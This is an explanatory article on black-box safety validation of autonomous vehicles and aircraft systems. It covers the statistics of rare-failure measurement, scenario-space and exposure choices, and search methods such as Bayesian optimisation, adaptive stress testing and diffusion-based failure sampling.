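# Testing autonomous systems for rare failures: scoring sampled scenarios and mapping failure regions

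## Why rare failures are hard to measure, and two ways to report them

Safety validation tests whether an autonomous system, such as a driverless car, an aircraft's collision-avoidance unit or a robot, behaves safely in the conditions it will meet in use. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual method. Testers first define a safety property, for instance that two aircraft must never be within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. They then run the system in a simulated environment, vary what happens around it, and look for failures, which are runs that violate the property. Most testers treat the system as a black box, giving it inputs and observing what it does, because mathematical proofs of safety rarely scale to systems this large.

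By the time a system is tested for rare failures, its designers have usually removed the common ones. A tester who runs ordinary situations at random may see ten thousand runs without a failure and still not know whether the system fails once in a hundred thousand runs or once in ten million. Two short calculations show how many runs it would take to find out by counting failures.

### What counting costs

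Suppose every run fails with the same unknown probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n runs all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is larger than about 3/n, that chance is below 5 percent, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. So after n runs without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on p is about 3/n. The bound is about 0.3 percent after 1,000 runs without a failure, and about one in 100,000 after 300,000. Here, 95 percent means that if p were above the bound, n runs would all pass less than one time in twenty.

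The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), in *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*, put the 2025 rate of road deaths at 1.10 per 100 million vehicle miles. If each mile is treated as one trial, a driverless fleet would need to drive about 273 million miles without a death to show that its rate is no higher. The required distance grows as human drivers improve. At the rate of 0.99 deaths per 100 million miles that NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) projects for the first quarter of 2026, it is 303 million miles.

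*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, contains the best-known version of this calculation. It used the 2013 rate of 1.09 and arrived at 275 million miles, which would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. Kalra and Paddock called this a lower bound because it assumes a perfect record. They calculated that estimating a fatality rate of 1.09 to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles. Showing that a fleet is 20 percent safer than human drivers, with an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it exists, would take 11 billion miles, or roughly 500 years for the same hundred cars.

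Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, reports in *Safety Impact* that its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the 273 million in the first calculation. Waymo says this is still too few for a statistically significant result on deaths alone. The 273 million is enough only if nobody dies, and a single death raises the requirement to about 430 million. The national average is also the wrong benchmark for a fleet that works in a few cities, and Waymo advises against using it. The total also combines miles driven by successive software releases, not by one unchanging system. The same record is ample for measuring more common outcomes. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles against a human benchmark of 3.77, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often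 than people*, found 81 percent fewer injury crashes per mile over about 50 million driverless miles.

Measuring p takes more runs than putting an upper bound on it. The natural estimate is the number of failures divided by the number of runs, n. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) gives the variance of this estimate as p(1 − p)/n, so the relative standard error is about 1/√(pn) when p is small. Getting it down to 10 percent takes n = 100/p runs, or about a hundred failures. Kalra and Paddock's 8.8 billion miles follow from nearly the same rule. They wanted an estimate "within 20 percent" with 95 percent confidence. A 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, so they needed a relative standard error of about 10 percent, which takes 96 deaths.

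For a failure probability of one in 100,000, *SCARCE* (2026) puts the required number of runs at about ten million. At ten seconds a run, these would take one simulator more than three years. The most likely result of stopping early is an estimate of exactly zero, as *Safe Start* (2026) points out. With 10,000 runs at this probability, nine in ten testers would see no failures.

| Failure probability per trial | Failure-free trials needed to put the 95% upper bound there | Trials needed for a 10% relative standard error |
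|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 10 million |
| 1.10 in 100 million (US road deaths per mile, 2025) | 273 million | 9.1 billion |

### From miles to scenarios

Most miles do not challenge the system, so testers prefer to work with scenarios. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, define a scenario as a sequence of scenes developing over time, where each scene is a snapshot of the surroundings and everyone in them. They describe ordinary driving as a long series of scenarios that occur at random in traffic, but a tester can choose which scenarios to run.

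A motorway cut-in from *Make Full Use of Testing Information* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the remaining terms. The system under test drives at 30 m/s (108 km/h). Another car is ahead of it in the next lane and starts to move into its lane three seconds into the run. The testers leave three values open: the gap between the cars at the start (30 to 110 m), the other car's speed (20 to 30 m/s) and the time it takes to change lanes (2 to 3 s). This description, with its ranges, is a *logical scenario*. Fixing all three values, say at 55 m, 21 m/s and 2.5 s, gives a *concrete scenario*, which a simulator can run once as a test. The *scenario space* is the set of all concrete scenarios within the ranges. Here it is a three-dimensional box, and each concrete scenario is a point in it.

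Testers decide whether a run has failed by comparing a *safety metric* with a threshold. Wu and colleagues use a risk indicator based on how much free area the car still has to drive in. They count a run as a failure if the indicator exceeds 0.8. It reaches 1 in a collision, so some near-collisions also count as failures.

The points where a system fails are often close together. Suppose the system fails whenever the starting gap is between 50 and 60 m and the other car drives slower than 22 m/s, however long the lane change takes. Those points form a *failure region*, a connected part of the scenario space in which the system fails. This region covers an eighth of the gap range and a fifth of the speed range, so its *volume share* is 2.5 percent of the space.

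How often such cut-ins happen is a separate matter. The *exposure distribution* describes how frequently each concrete scenario occurs in real operation; software engineers have long called the same thing an operational profile. If one motorway cut-in in 20,000 falls within the region, the *failure probability* is 0.00005 per cut-in, five hundred times smaller than the volume share. In symbols, with f(x) for the exposure density at the point x and F for all the failure regions together,

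p = ∫_F f(x) dx.

Zhao and colleagues define their "probability of failure per random scenario" in the same way, but over every condition the vehicle is designed for. A failure probability for motorway cut-ins alone covers one of many logical scenarios.

### What "accelerated" means

By the 100/p rule, measuring the failure probability in this example to within 10 percent would take two million cut-ins drawn from real traffic. A tester who spread the runs evenly over the box would hit the failure region about once in forty tries and have about 100 failures to study after 4,000 runs. The share of failing runs would then estimate the failure region's share of the box's volume, so the tester would still have to correct for exposure, which importance sampling does.

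Accelerated testing is any method that reaches the same precision as plain sampling with fewer runs. A faster simulator, or a thousand simulators running in parallel, saves time but doesn't reduce the number of runs needed. *SCARCE* gives the arithmetic for subset simulation, an established technique that approaches a rare event through a chain of less rare ones. If each stage has a conditional probability of one in ten, five stages lead to an event with a probability of one in 100,000. At 20,000 runs per stage, the total is 100,000 runs, a hundredth of what plain sampling needs.

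In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) instead fit a surrogate model, a fast statistical model that predicts the outcome of tests not yet run, and use its predictions to choose the next test. They report more accurate estimates with orders of magnitude fewer samples. In one of their cases, a neural network detects the runway as an aircraft approaches. The scenarios vary in glide slope angle and distance to the runway, and a failure occurs when the network does not detect the runway.

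Plain random sampling doesn't require knowing where the failures are, and its error formula holds wherever they are. Accelerated methods save runs by concentrating them where earlier results or a fitted model suggest failures are likely, so their estimates depend on that guidance being right. In subset simulation, for example, the same samples both set the threshold for each stage and estimate its probability, so errors can carry over from one stage to the next.

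### Points and areas

Wu and colleagues sort the existing ways of judging a system from its test runs into two groups. Points-based methods judge the system by the number or percentage of concrete scenarios in which it failed. Areas-based methods identify the failure regions, which Wu and colleagues call "hazardous domains", and judge the system by how many there are and how they are distributed.

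They introduced the labels, but both practices are older. They place three earlier studies in the points-based group. Bussler and colleagues (2020) counted the hazardous scenarios that an evolutionary search had found, while Feng and colleagues (2020) and Ding and colleagues (2021) used accident or collision rates. The international standard ISO 34502 also belongs in this group because it uses the ratio of scenarios passed. For the other group, they cite Mullins and colleagues (2018), who clustered failing scenarios to find the regions and their boundaries, and Batsch and colleagues (2019), who trained a classifier to locate the boundary between passing and failing.

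Similar distinctions go by other names. *Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2025) contrasts "volume-based" with "probability-based" evaluation. These produce two kinds of score, volume share and failure probability. Zhao and colleagues recount that software engineers separate debug testing, which looks for faults and typically ignores the operational profile, from acceptance testing, which depends on it. The two types of testing differ in their purpose and in where the tests come from, and either can produce a score or a map.

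Suppose two systems each fail at 2.5 percent of evenly spaced points in the cut-in space. The first fails only in the block described above, and the second fails in five small pockets scattered across the space. A points-based score rates them equal. A map shows the first system's engineers one combination of gap and speed to investigate, and the second system's engineers perhaps five separate faults. Wu and colleagues make a related criticism, that points-based methods ignore the correlation between parameters. In the invented example, a gap of 55 m and a speed of 21 m/s are dangerous only in combination, which an overall percentage would not reveal.

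The percentage of tested points that fail also depends on how the points were chosen. It estimates the volume share if the points are evenly spread, and the failure probability if they are drawn from the exposure distribution. It estimates neither if a search algorithm picked the points because they looked dangerous, and a better algorithm would raise the percentage for the same car.

Real failure regions tend to have irregular boundaries, which makes their extent and size hard to compute, especially in spaces with many parameters. A map drawn without an exposure distribution also does not show how often the system will enter a region.

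### Three tasks

An older and better established way to divide the work is by what the tester wants to find. Corso and colleagues define three tasks. *Falsification* is the search for any one x at which the system violates its safety property. *Most-likely failure analysis* is the search for the failing x with the greatest likelihood under the exposure distribution. *Failure probability estimation* computes p, the chance that a scenario drawn from that distribution ends in failure. In the cut-in example, the answers would be a single failing run, the failing combination of gap, speed and duration most common in traffic, and a failure probability of 0.00005.

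One failing run proves that the system can fail and gives engineers something to reproduce, but it doesn't show how often the system fails. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) observes that falsification methods also tend to settle on a single failure, often the most likely or most severe, and leave the rest of the space unexplored. Finding the most likely failure doesn't show whether the failure region around it is large or tiny. An approval authority would want the probability of failure for certification, but that number alone doesn't locate the fault.

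Moss and colleagues argue that estimating the failure probability accomplishes all three tasks, because the estimate requires a distribution of failures, and the tester finds failures while building it and can then pick out the likeliest. This is true of methods that, like theirs, keep the failing scenarios and their likelihoods. They also list characterising all the failure regions as a goal of estimation, to show developers where the system is weak.

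A map of the failure regions can serve the three tasks directly. Any point inside a region is a failure. The most likely failure is the point in the mapped regions with the highest exposure density, and the failure probability is the integral of that density over the regions. The last two results require an exposure distribution, which the map does not supply, and errors in the map's boundaries carry over into them. They also cover only the regions the search has found. If the cut-in system had a second failure region that occurred just as often in traffic, and the search had missed it, the computed probability would be half the true one.

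## Setting up the test: scenario space, failure criterion and exposure

Before the first run, testers decide which parameters to vary and how far, which outcomes count as failures, and how often to assume each scenario occurs in real operation. Each of these choices can change the reported result several-fold, even if the car stays the same.

### Parameters and their ranges

A recording of a cut-in gives the position of every nearby car many times a second. A logical scenario keeps a few numbers from the recording and fills in the rest with assumptions. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) keep only the gap between the two cars and the difference in their speeds when the other car starts to move over. They assume that the other car then holds its speed and does not react to the car under test.

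De Gelder and Op den Camp (2024), in *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, tested how much such assumptions matter. They took manoeuvres from drone recordings of German motorways, simulated how four models of an attentive driver would handle each one, then repeated the simulations with the manoeuvres reduced to parameters. Treating a lane change as instantaneous generally produced many failures that the full recordings did not, because the driver model had less time to react. Where the car ahead braked, a description close to the one in UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, mostly erred by missing failures. Extra parameters often brought the results closer to the full recordings, but they make the scenario space harder to cover and the exposure distribution harder to estimate.

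The ranges can come from physics and speed limits. They can also come from data, if testers fit a distribution to recorded scenarios and keep the range that contains, say, 99 percent of it. De Gelder and Op den Camp (2023), in *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable*, instead set the range by how often the system would meet a scenario outside it:

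E[n] · (1 − P(x in range)) = ε.

Here E[n] is the expected number of such scenarios per hour of driving, and ε is the number per hour that the testers are willing to leave out.

The two rules can give very different ranges. *Scenario Parameter Generation Method and Scenario Representativeness Metric for Scenario-Based Assessment* (2022) uses 63 hours of driving by 20 people, which contained 289 cut-ins, or about 4.6 an hour. At that rate, a range that covers 99 percent of cut-ins excludes one every 22 hours. To exclude only one every 10,000 hours, the range would have to cover all but one in 46,000 cut-ins, and 289 observations are too few to determine the limits of such a range.

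Testers therefore have to extrapolate. One method in the 2023 paper, kernel density estimation, places a small bell curve on every recorded scenario and adds the curves. Beyond the most extreme observation, the result depends mainly on how wide the testers made the curves. The other method fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the values above a high threshold. Extreme value theory justifies that shape for the tail of most distributions, but the fit uses only a small part of the data.

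Wide ranges also bring in collisions that no driver could avoid. Liu and colleagues calculate how hard the car would have to brake in each cut-in and compare this with how hard human drivers braked in recorded cut-ins. They exclude scenarios that would need harder braking than any driver managed, and scenarios that need little or no response. The first exclusion lowers the share of the space in which the car fails, and the second raises it.

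### What counts as a failure

The simplest failure criterion is a collision, but collisions are rare, so testers often use a safety metric that also includes near misses. The most common is time to collision, the time until impact if both vehicles kept their course and speed. Changing the criterion can change which system looks safer. De Gelder and Op den Camp simulated 362 recorded cut-ins at ten starting distances each (3,620 runs) and judged every run by several criteria.

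| Driver model | Collisions | Runs with time to collision below 1 s |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility-Sensitive Safety | 266 | 157 |
| Model based on a clause of UN Regulation 157 | 349 | 2,249 |
| Fuzzy Safety Model | 387 | 205 |
| Careful and competent human driver | 538 | 457 |

The model based on the regulation has the second-fewest collisions and by far the most near misses. It brakes only once the time to collision has dropped below a threshold, so it often comes very close to the other car before stopping in time. In the same runs, its failure rate is 10 percent if failure means a collision and 62 percent if it means a near miss. The other three models have more collisions than near misses because some cars cut in so tightly that they hit the side of the car under test. Those cars were never in front of it, so the simulation never calculated a time to collision and recorded no near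 miss.

The length of a run also affects the result. In *Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles*, the share of dangerous scenarios rose from 3.6 to 17.2 percent as the time horizon grew from 0.2 to 5 seconds, because a run that becomes dangerous at any point counts as dangerous. A short horizon can also end a run before the failure happens. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a car brakes hard for a hazard and then risks being hit from behind. A test that stops when the first conflict is over, or leaves out the car behind, would record a pass.

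Some systems can behave differently each time they meet the same scenario. In the companion paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran each concrete scenario three times and counted it as a failure if any run ended in a collision. Under this rule, the result depends on the number of runs. A scenario in which the car crashes one time in five has a 49 percent chance of counting as a failure after three runs and an 89 percent chance after ten. De Gelder and Op den Camp (2023) instead give each scenario a probability of failure. The accuracy of both methods depends on the accuracy of the simulator.

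### Where exposure data come from

A test plan can be complete without an exposure distribution. *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (2018), which introduced the term "logical scenario", requires parameter ranges but makes probability distributions optional. Zhao and colleagues similarly describe the operational design domain, the set of conditions a system is designed for, as an operational profile without the distribution.

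For road vehicles, the distribution usually comes from naturalistic driving data, recordings of people driving in ordinary traffic. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a literature review, lists field operational tests as another source. The datasets vary widely in size. One of the largest comes from the Safety Pilot programme in Ann Arbor, Michigan, described in *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles, Part II* (2019). *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020) extracted more than 400,000 cut-ins from it.

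| Source | Recording | Cut-ins found |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Pilot | 2,842 vehicles, 34.9 million miles, one city | 414,770 |
| Argoverse 2, used by Liu and colleagues | Public dataset for predicting vehicle motion | 11,701 |
| HighD, used by de Gelder and Op den Camp | Drone footage of six German motorway sites | 2,992 |
| One car with 20 drivers | 63 hours on a prescribed route | 289 |

These counts depend on how the researchers define a cut-in. The 2019 Safety Pilot study kept only cut-ins with a gap of at most 90 m and speeds between 2 and 40 m/s. De Gelder and Op den Camp reduced their 2,992 cut-ins to 362 by requiring the other car to be at least 5 percent slower and less than two seconds ahead. If all of a system's failures fall among those 362, its failure probability per cut-in is about eight times higher after filtering, because fewer events count as cut-ins.

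Dangerous scenarios are the ones with the fewest recordings. *Few-Shot Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Scenario Similarity Learning* (2024) plots the exposure of cut-ins together with the boundary beyond which a car crashes, and the exposure on the crash side is close to zero. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often cars driving fast through an intersection start to brake. The dataset contained two examples, which gave a rate of 1,800 per hour of such driving. Under the paper's assumption of exponentially distributed waiting times, a 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 220 to 5,000 per hour.

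Liu and colleagues had the same difficulty with human mistakes, which are too rare in driving data to give a realistic crash rate. To simulate these mistakes, they made each vehicle occasionally ignore one of its neighbours, and adjusted how often this happened until the mix of crashes matched accident statistics. The simulated human drivers then crashed 2.93 times per million miles, against 3.00 in Michigan's records. Tuning to accident statistics makes some agreement likely, and a correct total does not show that each dangerous scenario occurs at the right frequency.

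Even abundant data collected before deployment don't exactly describe an automated car's exposure, because they record traffic around human drivers and the automated car can change what happens around it. Liu and colleagues note that a car can encounter fewer cut-ins by not lingering in other drivers' blind spots. Two automated cars on the same road may therefore have different exposure distributions.

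The distribution also changes over time. Zhao and colleagues mention new roads and roadworks. *CUBICS* (2026), which estimates the performance of machine-learning components, says that many risk-assessment methods still struggle with uncertain or evolving operational profiles, among other problems. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) treats the true distribution as unknown and uses Bayesian inference to carry that uncertainty into its results. Popov and colleagues try a range of values for quantities they cannot measure and check whether the answer changes much.

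In aviation, the equivalent source is flight records, but testers do not always have them. For the runway detector, Moss and colleagues assumed that glide slope angles follow a normal distribution with a mean of 3 degrees and a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees. They say that historical flight data would give more accurate estimates, and that the failure probability depends largely on the distribution chosen. For example, under their assumption 0.13 percent of approaches are steeper than 4.5 degrees, but a standard deviation of 0.6 degrees would raise that share nearly fivefold, to 0.62 percent.

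### Failure rate, volume share and failure probability

Let I(x) be 1 if the system fails in the concrete scenario x and 0 if it passes. Let Ω be the scenario space and V its volume, with f(x) again standing for the exposure density. Then

volume share = (1/V) ∫_Ω I(x) dx

failure probability = ∫_Ω I(x) f(x) dx.

Both are integrals of the same failure indicator, but only the second is weighted by exposure. If outcomes are random, the chance of failure at x replaces I(x) in both formulas.

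The *failure rate* is the share of the tests actually run that failed. If the testers drew them from a density q(x), it estimates

∫_Ω I(x) q(x) dx.

This is the volume share if q is uniform and the failure probability if q equals f. If a search algorithm keeps changing q as it learns, the failure rate does not estimate a fixed quantity.

When testers spread their tests uniformly across the scenario space and 96 percent pass, they have estimated that failure regions fill 4 percent of the space. The percentage of sampled scenarios that fail is therefore an estimate of the failure regions' total area, but it doesn't show where those regions are.

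Moss and colleagues ran 999 tests on the runway detector, and it failed 571 of them (57 percent), but they estimated its failure probability at 0.58 percent. If they had drawn the 999 tests from their assumed exposure distribution, they would have expected about six failures. The 57 percent shows that their search was good at finding failures, but it describes the detector poorly.

Liu and colleagues report a similar contrast for Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. It collided in 79 percent of tests in which a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk, in 71 percent of those in which an oncoming car drifted into its lane, and in none of the cut-in tests. The researchers had deliberately run more tests where the risk was high. In their separate simulation of whole journeys, weighted by exposure, the system crashed 0.00301 times per mile, or about once in 330 miles, which is roughly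 a thousand times the human rate. Nobody could have calculated this rate from the percentages for each type of test.

### A cut-in with two failure regions

In the following invented example, all three quantities can be calculated exactly. It has two parameters, as in Liu and colleagues' cut-in. The gap ranges from 30 to 130 m, and the other car's speed ranges from 15 m/s slower than the car under test to 15 m/s faster. Real studies use spaces of similar size. *Few-Shot Scenario Testing for Autonomous Vehicles Based on Neighborhood Coverage and Similarity* (2024), for example, uses gaps of up to 90 m and relative speeds from −20 to 10 m/s.

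The car fails in two rectangular regions. Region A contains cut-ins by much slower cars, which almost never happen. Region B is small and contains milder cut-ins, where the car may have a fault in how it tracks other vehicles. The exposure density is constant within each region.

| | Region A | Region B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | 30 to 60 m | 40 to 43 m | |
| Other car slower by | 11 to 15 m/s | 7 to 8 m/s | |
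| Share of the scenario space | 4% | 0.1% | 4.1% |
| Exposure, per million cut-ins | 1 | 50 | 51 |
| Share of the failing area | 98% | 2% | 100% |
| Share of the failure probability | 2% | 98% | 100% |

The volume share is 4.1 percent, nearly all of it from region A. The failure probability is 5.1 in 100,000, nearly all of it from region B, because traffic produces any particular cut-in in B 2,000 times as often as one in A. A tester who ran 10,000 uniformly spread tests would expect 410 failures, 400 of them in A. One who drew 10,000 tests from real traffic would expect about half a failure and would most likely see none.

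Now suppose the testers double both ranges, so that the gap can be up to 230 m and the other car up to 45 m/s faster. The added scenarios are all safe, and none of them ever occurs, because no car overtakes at such speeds and a lane change more than 130 m ahead is not a cut-in in the exposure data. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022) defines the volume of a scenario space as the product of its parameter ranges, multiplied by the number of combinations of any discrete parameters. Doubling two ranges therefore quadruples the volume. The volume share falls from 4.1 to about 1 percent and the pass rate in uniform tests rises from 95.9 to 99 percent, but the failure probability is still 5.1 in 100,000.

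If the added scenarios did occur in traffic, the failure probability per cut-in would also fall, because the same failures would be divided among more cut-ins. Failures per hour of driving would not change.

The volume share also depends on the scale of each parameter. A tester who wants more tests at short range might space the gaps evenly on a logarithmic scale. Region A would then fill 6.3 percent of the original space instead of 4 percent, and the total volume share would be 6.5 percent, although the ranges and the car are the same. The failure probability would not change, because the exposure density changes with the scale. Volume shares are comparable only between systems tested with the same parameters, ranges, scales, failure criterion and horizon.

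The failure probability has a different weakness, because it requires measuring the exposures of regions A and B, which are 1 and 50 in a million. A dataset with 414,770 cut-ins, like Safety Pilot's, would contain about 21 from B and most likely none from A. If it had none from A, the 3/n rule would put an upper bound of about 7 in a million on A's exposure. With 11,701 cut-ins, as in Argoverse 2, the most likely count is zero for both regions, and zero counts would give each an upper bound of about 256 in a million, about five times B's true exposure. Any more precise estimate would have to come from the tail of a fitted distribution, where the testers had no data.

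## Searching for failures with a limited number of runs

If testers drew 10,000 cut-ins from real traffic, the car with failure regions A and B would most likely pass them all. Testers limited to a few hundred runs have to use the completed runs to choose the next ones. Passing runs help if the simulator records how close each came to failing, because testers can then try slightly more severe versions of the near misses.

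*Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* covers 86 papers on searching for failures from 2017 to 2020 alone. Optimisation with a surrogate model suits scenarios with a few parameters, while adaptive stress testing and generative sampling suit failures that build up over many time steps.

### Optimisation with a surrogate model

Awasthi, Imran and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function*, tested software that plans a car's path as it follows or overtakes a slower car. They varied the two cars' speeds and the starting distance between them. The software could fail by steering the car off the road or by finding no valid path at all. The search had four steps:

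1. Run 15 tests spread across the scenario space.
2. Fit a Gaussian process to the results. For any untested scenario x, this surrogate model gives a predicted result μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x), which grows with distance from the completed tests.
3. Use the predictions to choose the next test, and run it.
4. Add the result, refit the model and repeat until the budget runs out.

The outcome depends heavily on the rule in step 3. One common rule picks the scenario with the highest *probability of improvement*, the chance of a result worse for the car than the worst so far, y⁺, by at least a margin ξ:

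PI(x) = Φ((μ(x) − y⁺ − ξ) / σ(x)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose a run fails if the car strays 3.5 m from the centre line, the worst run so far reached 3.0 m, and ξ is zero. For a scenario close to that run, the model predicts 3.05 m with a standard deviation of 0.05 m. For one in an unexplored corner, it predicts 2 m with a standard deviation of 1 m. The nearby scenario has an 84 percent chance of improvement and the distant one 16 percent, so the rule picks the nearby one. But the nearby scenario has almost no chance of reaching 3.5 m, while the distant one has a 7 percent chance.

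Thompson sampling, an alternative rule, draws a random function that fits the results so far and tests the scenario where that function is highest. Given only these two scenarios, it would pick the distant one about one time in seven. Awasthi and colleagues repeated each search ten times, with up to 150 runs per search. Probability of improvement missed one of the two failure types in five of the ten searches when the model used the car's sideways movement, and in two when it used only whether the software had found a path. Thompson sampling found both types in every search, typically in fewer than 100 runs.

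They compared this with a grid of 1,331 runs, which is a weak baseline. The grid contained 52 failures of one type and 56 of the other, so picking grid points at random would have found both types after about 37 runs on average. With six parameters, one search needed 472 runs to find a failure type that random picking would find about once in 28 runs. Alternating between the two measurements made the search more reliable. Failures that make up 4 percent of the space are too common to show how many runs a surrogate can save. Moss and colleagues' runway detector is a harder case, because it failed most of their tests but by their estimate would rarely fail in use.

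This kind of search needs control over the scenario's parameters and, ideally, a continuous measure of how close each run came to failing. With only pass or fail results, the surrogate model can't guide the search until a run fails. The search returns a list of tested scenarios and the fitted surrogate. Wu and colleagues instead use a tree search that directs new tests to the boundary between passing and failing, which is more useful for mapping failure regions.

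### Adaptive stress testing

A surrogate becomes difficult to fit when the tester can disturb the system at every moment of a run. Errors in six sensor readings over 200 time steps, for example, amount to 1,200 parameters. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, treat the choice of disturbances as a series of decisions and use reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error to maximise a reward. At each step, the agent picks a disturbance, such as a turn by another aircraft, and receives

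- log p(x | s), the logarithm of how likely disturbance x is in the current state s, at each step before the end;
- a fixed bonus if the run ends in a failure;
- −d if it ends without one, where d is the miss distance, such as the closest the two aircraft came.

Adding log-likelihoods is equivalent to multiplying likelihoods, so if the bonus and the penalty are far enough apart, the sequence with the highest total is the most likely one that ends in a failure. Without the likelihood term, the agent could cause a crash by making another car swerve into the system's path at the last moment, which would reveal little about the system.

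The simulator must be able to restart, advance one step from a given random seed, and report the step's likelihood, the miss distance and whether a failure occurred. It doesn't have to expose its internal state. Lee and colleagues needed a search that could work without that access because they had prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid a collision, only as compiled software. For each starting situation, the search returns the best sequence it found as a list of seeds, which engineers can replay.

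A search of 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft, with 2,000 runs for each, found near mid-air collisions in 18. In several, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds the simulated pilot took to respond. In others, the pilot first flew opposite to the advised direction, which real pilots do not normally do. The other 82 results are inconclusive, because the search may have missed a near mid-air collision or none may have been possible.

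Differential adaptive stress testing runs two simulators from the same seeds, one with the new system and one with a baseline, and rewards failures of the new system in which the baseline stays safe. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes the standard version of adaptive stress testing for ships.

### Generative samplers

Adaptive stress testing tends to settle on one kind of failure. Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, try to sample all kinds, each in proportion to its likelihood. If p(x) is the probability density of a whole sequence of disturbances x, the target is

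p*(x) ∝ p(x) if x causes a failure, and 0 otherwise.

The testers use a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to turn random noise into realistic data in small steps and is best known for generating images. They first run random disturbance sequences and score each by its robustness, or how far the system stayed from failing. They set a threshold so that the worst 30 to 50 percent of runs score below it, and train the model on the sequences and their scores. The model then generates new sequences aimed at robustness levels between the threshold and failure. The testers run these, lower the threshold, retrain on the runs below it, and repeat until the threshold reaches failure.

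The method needs a simulator that accepts a whole disturbance sequence and returns a robustness score, a model of how likely each disturbance is, and many runs (50,000 to 100,000 in these experiments). It produces a trained sampler that can keep generating varied failures.

To check the variety of the generated samples, Delecki and colleagues collected 1,000 failures of each test system by plain random sampling. For a simulated lunar lander, this took two billion runs, equivalent to 520 days on one processor core. They measured the share of these failures that had at least one generated sample nearby.

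| System and method | Generated samples that failed | Known failures covered |
|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander, diffusion | 67% | 88% |
| Lunar lander, adaptive stress testing | 91% | 3% |
| F-16 ground-collision avoidance, diffusion | 69% | 98% |
| F-16 ground-collision avoidance, adaptive stress testing | 41% | 0.2% |

A method designed to find the single most likely failure is expected to have low coverage. But on the lander, the method that found more failures covered far fewer of the known ones. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) uses the same kind of model to generate sensor errors that cause collisions at an intersection.

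### A commercial truck

Most demonstrations of both methods used simple driver models. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), including co-authors from the trucking company Torc Robotics, tried both methods on a commercial autonomous truck's driving software. In their simulated scenario, a vehicle cuts in ahead of the truck while sensor noise shifts where the truck perceives that vehicle to be.

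They assumed normally distributed noise that grows with distance. Along the road, its standard deviation is 1 m plus 2 percent of the distance, or 2 m for a vehicle 50 m ahead. They treated this as the most noise a specification would allow and did not measure it on a real sensor.

| Method | Collisions in 1,000 training runs | Evaluation runs | Collisions in evaluation | Average log-likelihood of the noise |
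|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | no training | 2,000 | 0 | |
| Adaptive stress testing | 87.7% | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 2.4% | 300 | 3% | −1,491 |

Both methods found collisions where random sampling had found none. The 300 evaluation runs don't include the 1,000 training runs that each method also used, or the roughly 4,500 more spent tuning adaptive stress testing. Even so, diffusion-based sampling produced 24 collisions during training alone, in half as many runs as random sampling used.

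Adaptive stress testing found many more collisions, but they required noise that was much less likely. Both differences are partly due to the reward's heavy penalty for runs without a collision. In the tuning runs, the smallest penalties led to more likely noise and fewer collisions. The trained agent also caused a collision in all 200 runs in which the researchers moved the cut-in 5 m closer or farther away.

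Diffusion-based sampling produced nine collisions in its 300 evaluation runs. To avoid four of them, the truck would have had to brake harder than 7 m/s², which it physically could not do. Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planning software. Another ten runs were near misses, with a time to collision below 1.5 seconds.

An engineer can't learn much from a list of 300 noise sequences, so the researchers summarised those from adaptive stress testing with principal component analysis. This technique finds the patterns over time that account for most of the variation between sequences, so that a few numbers can describe each one. They grouped the results into three clusters and converted each cluster back into a typical noise sequence, called an "eigenfailure". The truck crashed in every scenario in which they replayed these sequences. The largest values in the patterns came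 just before the collision, which shows when position errors matter most.

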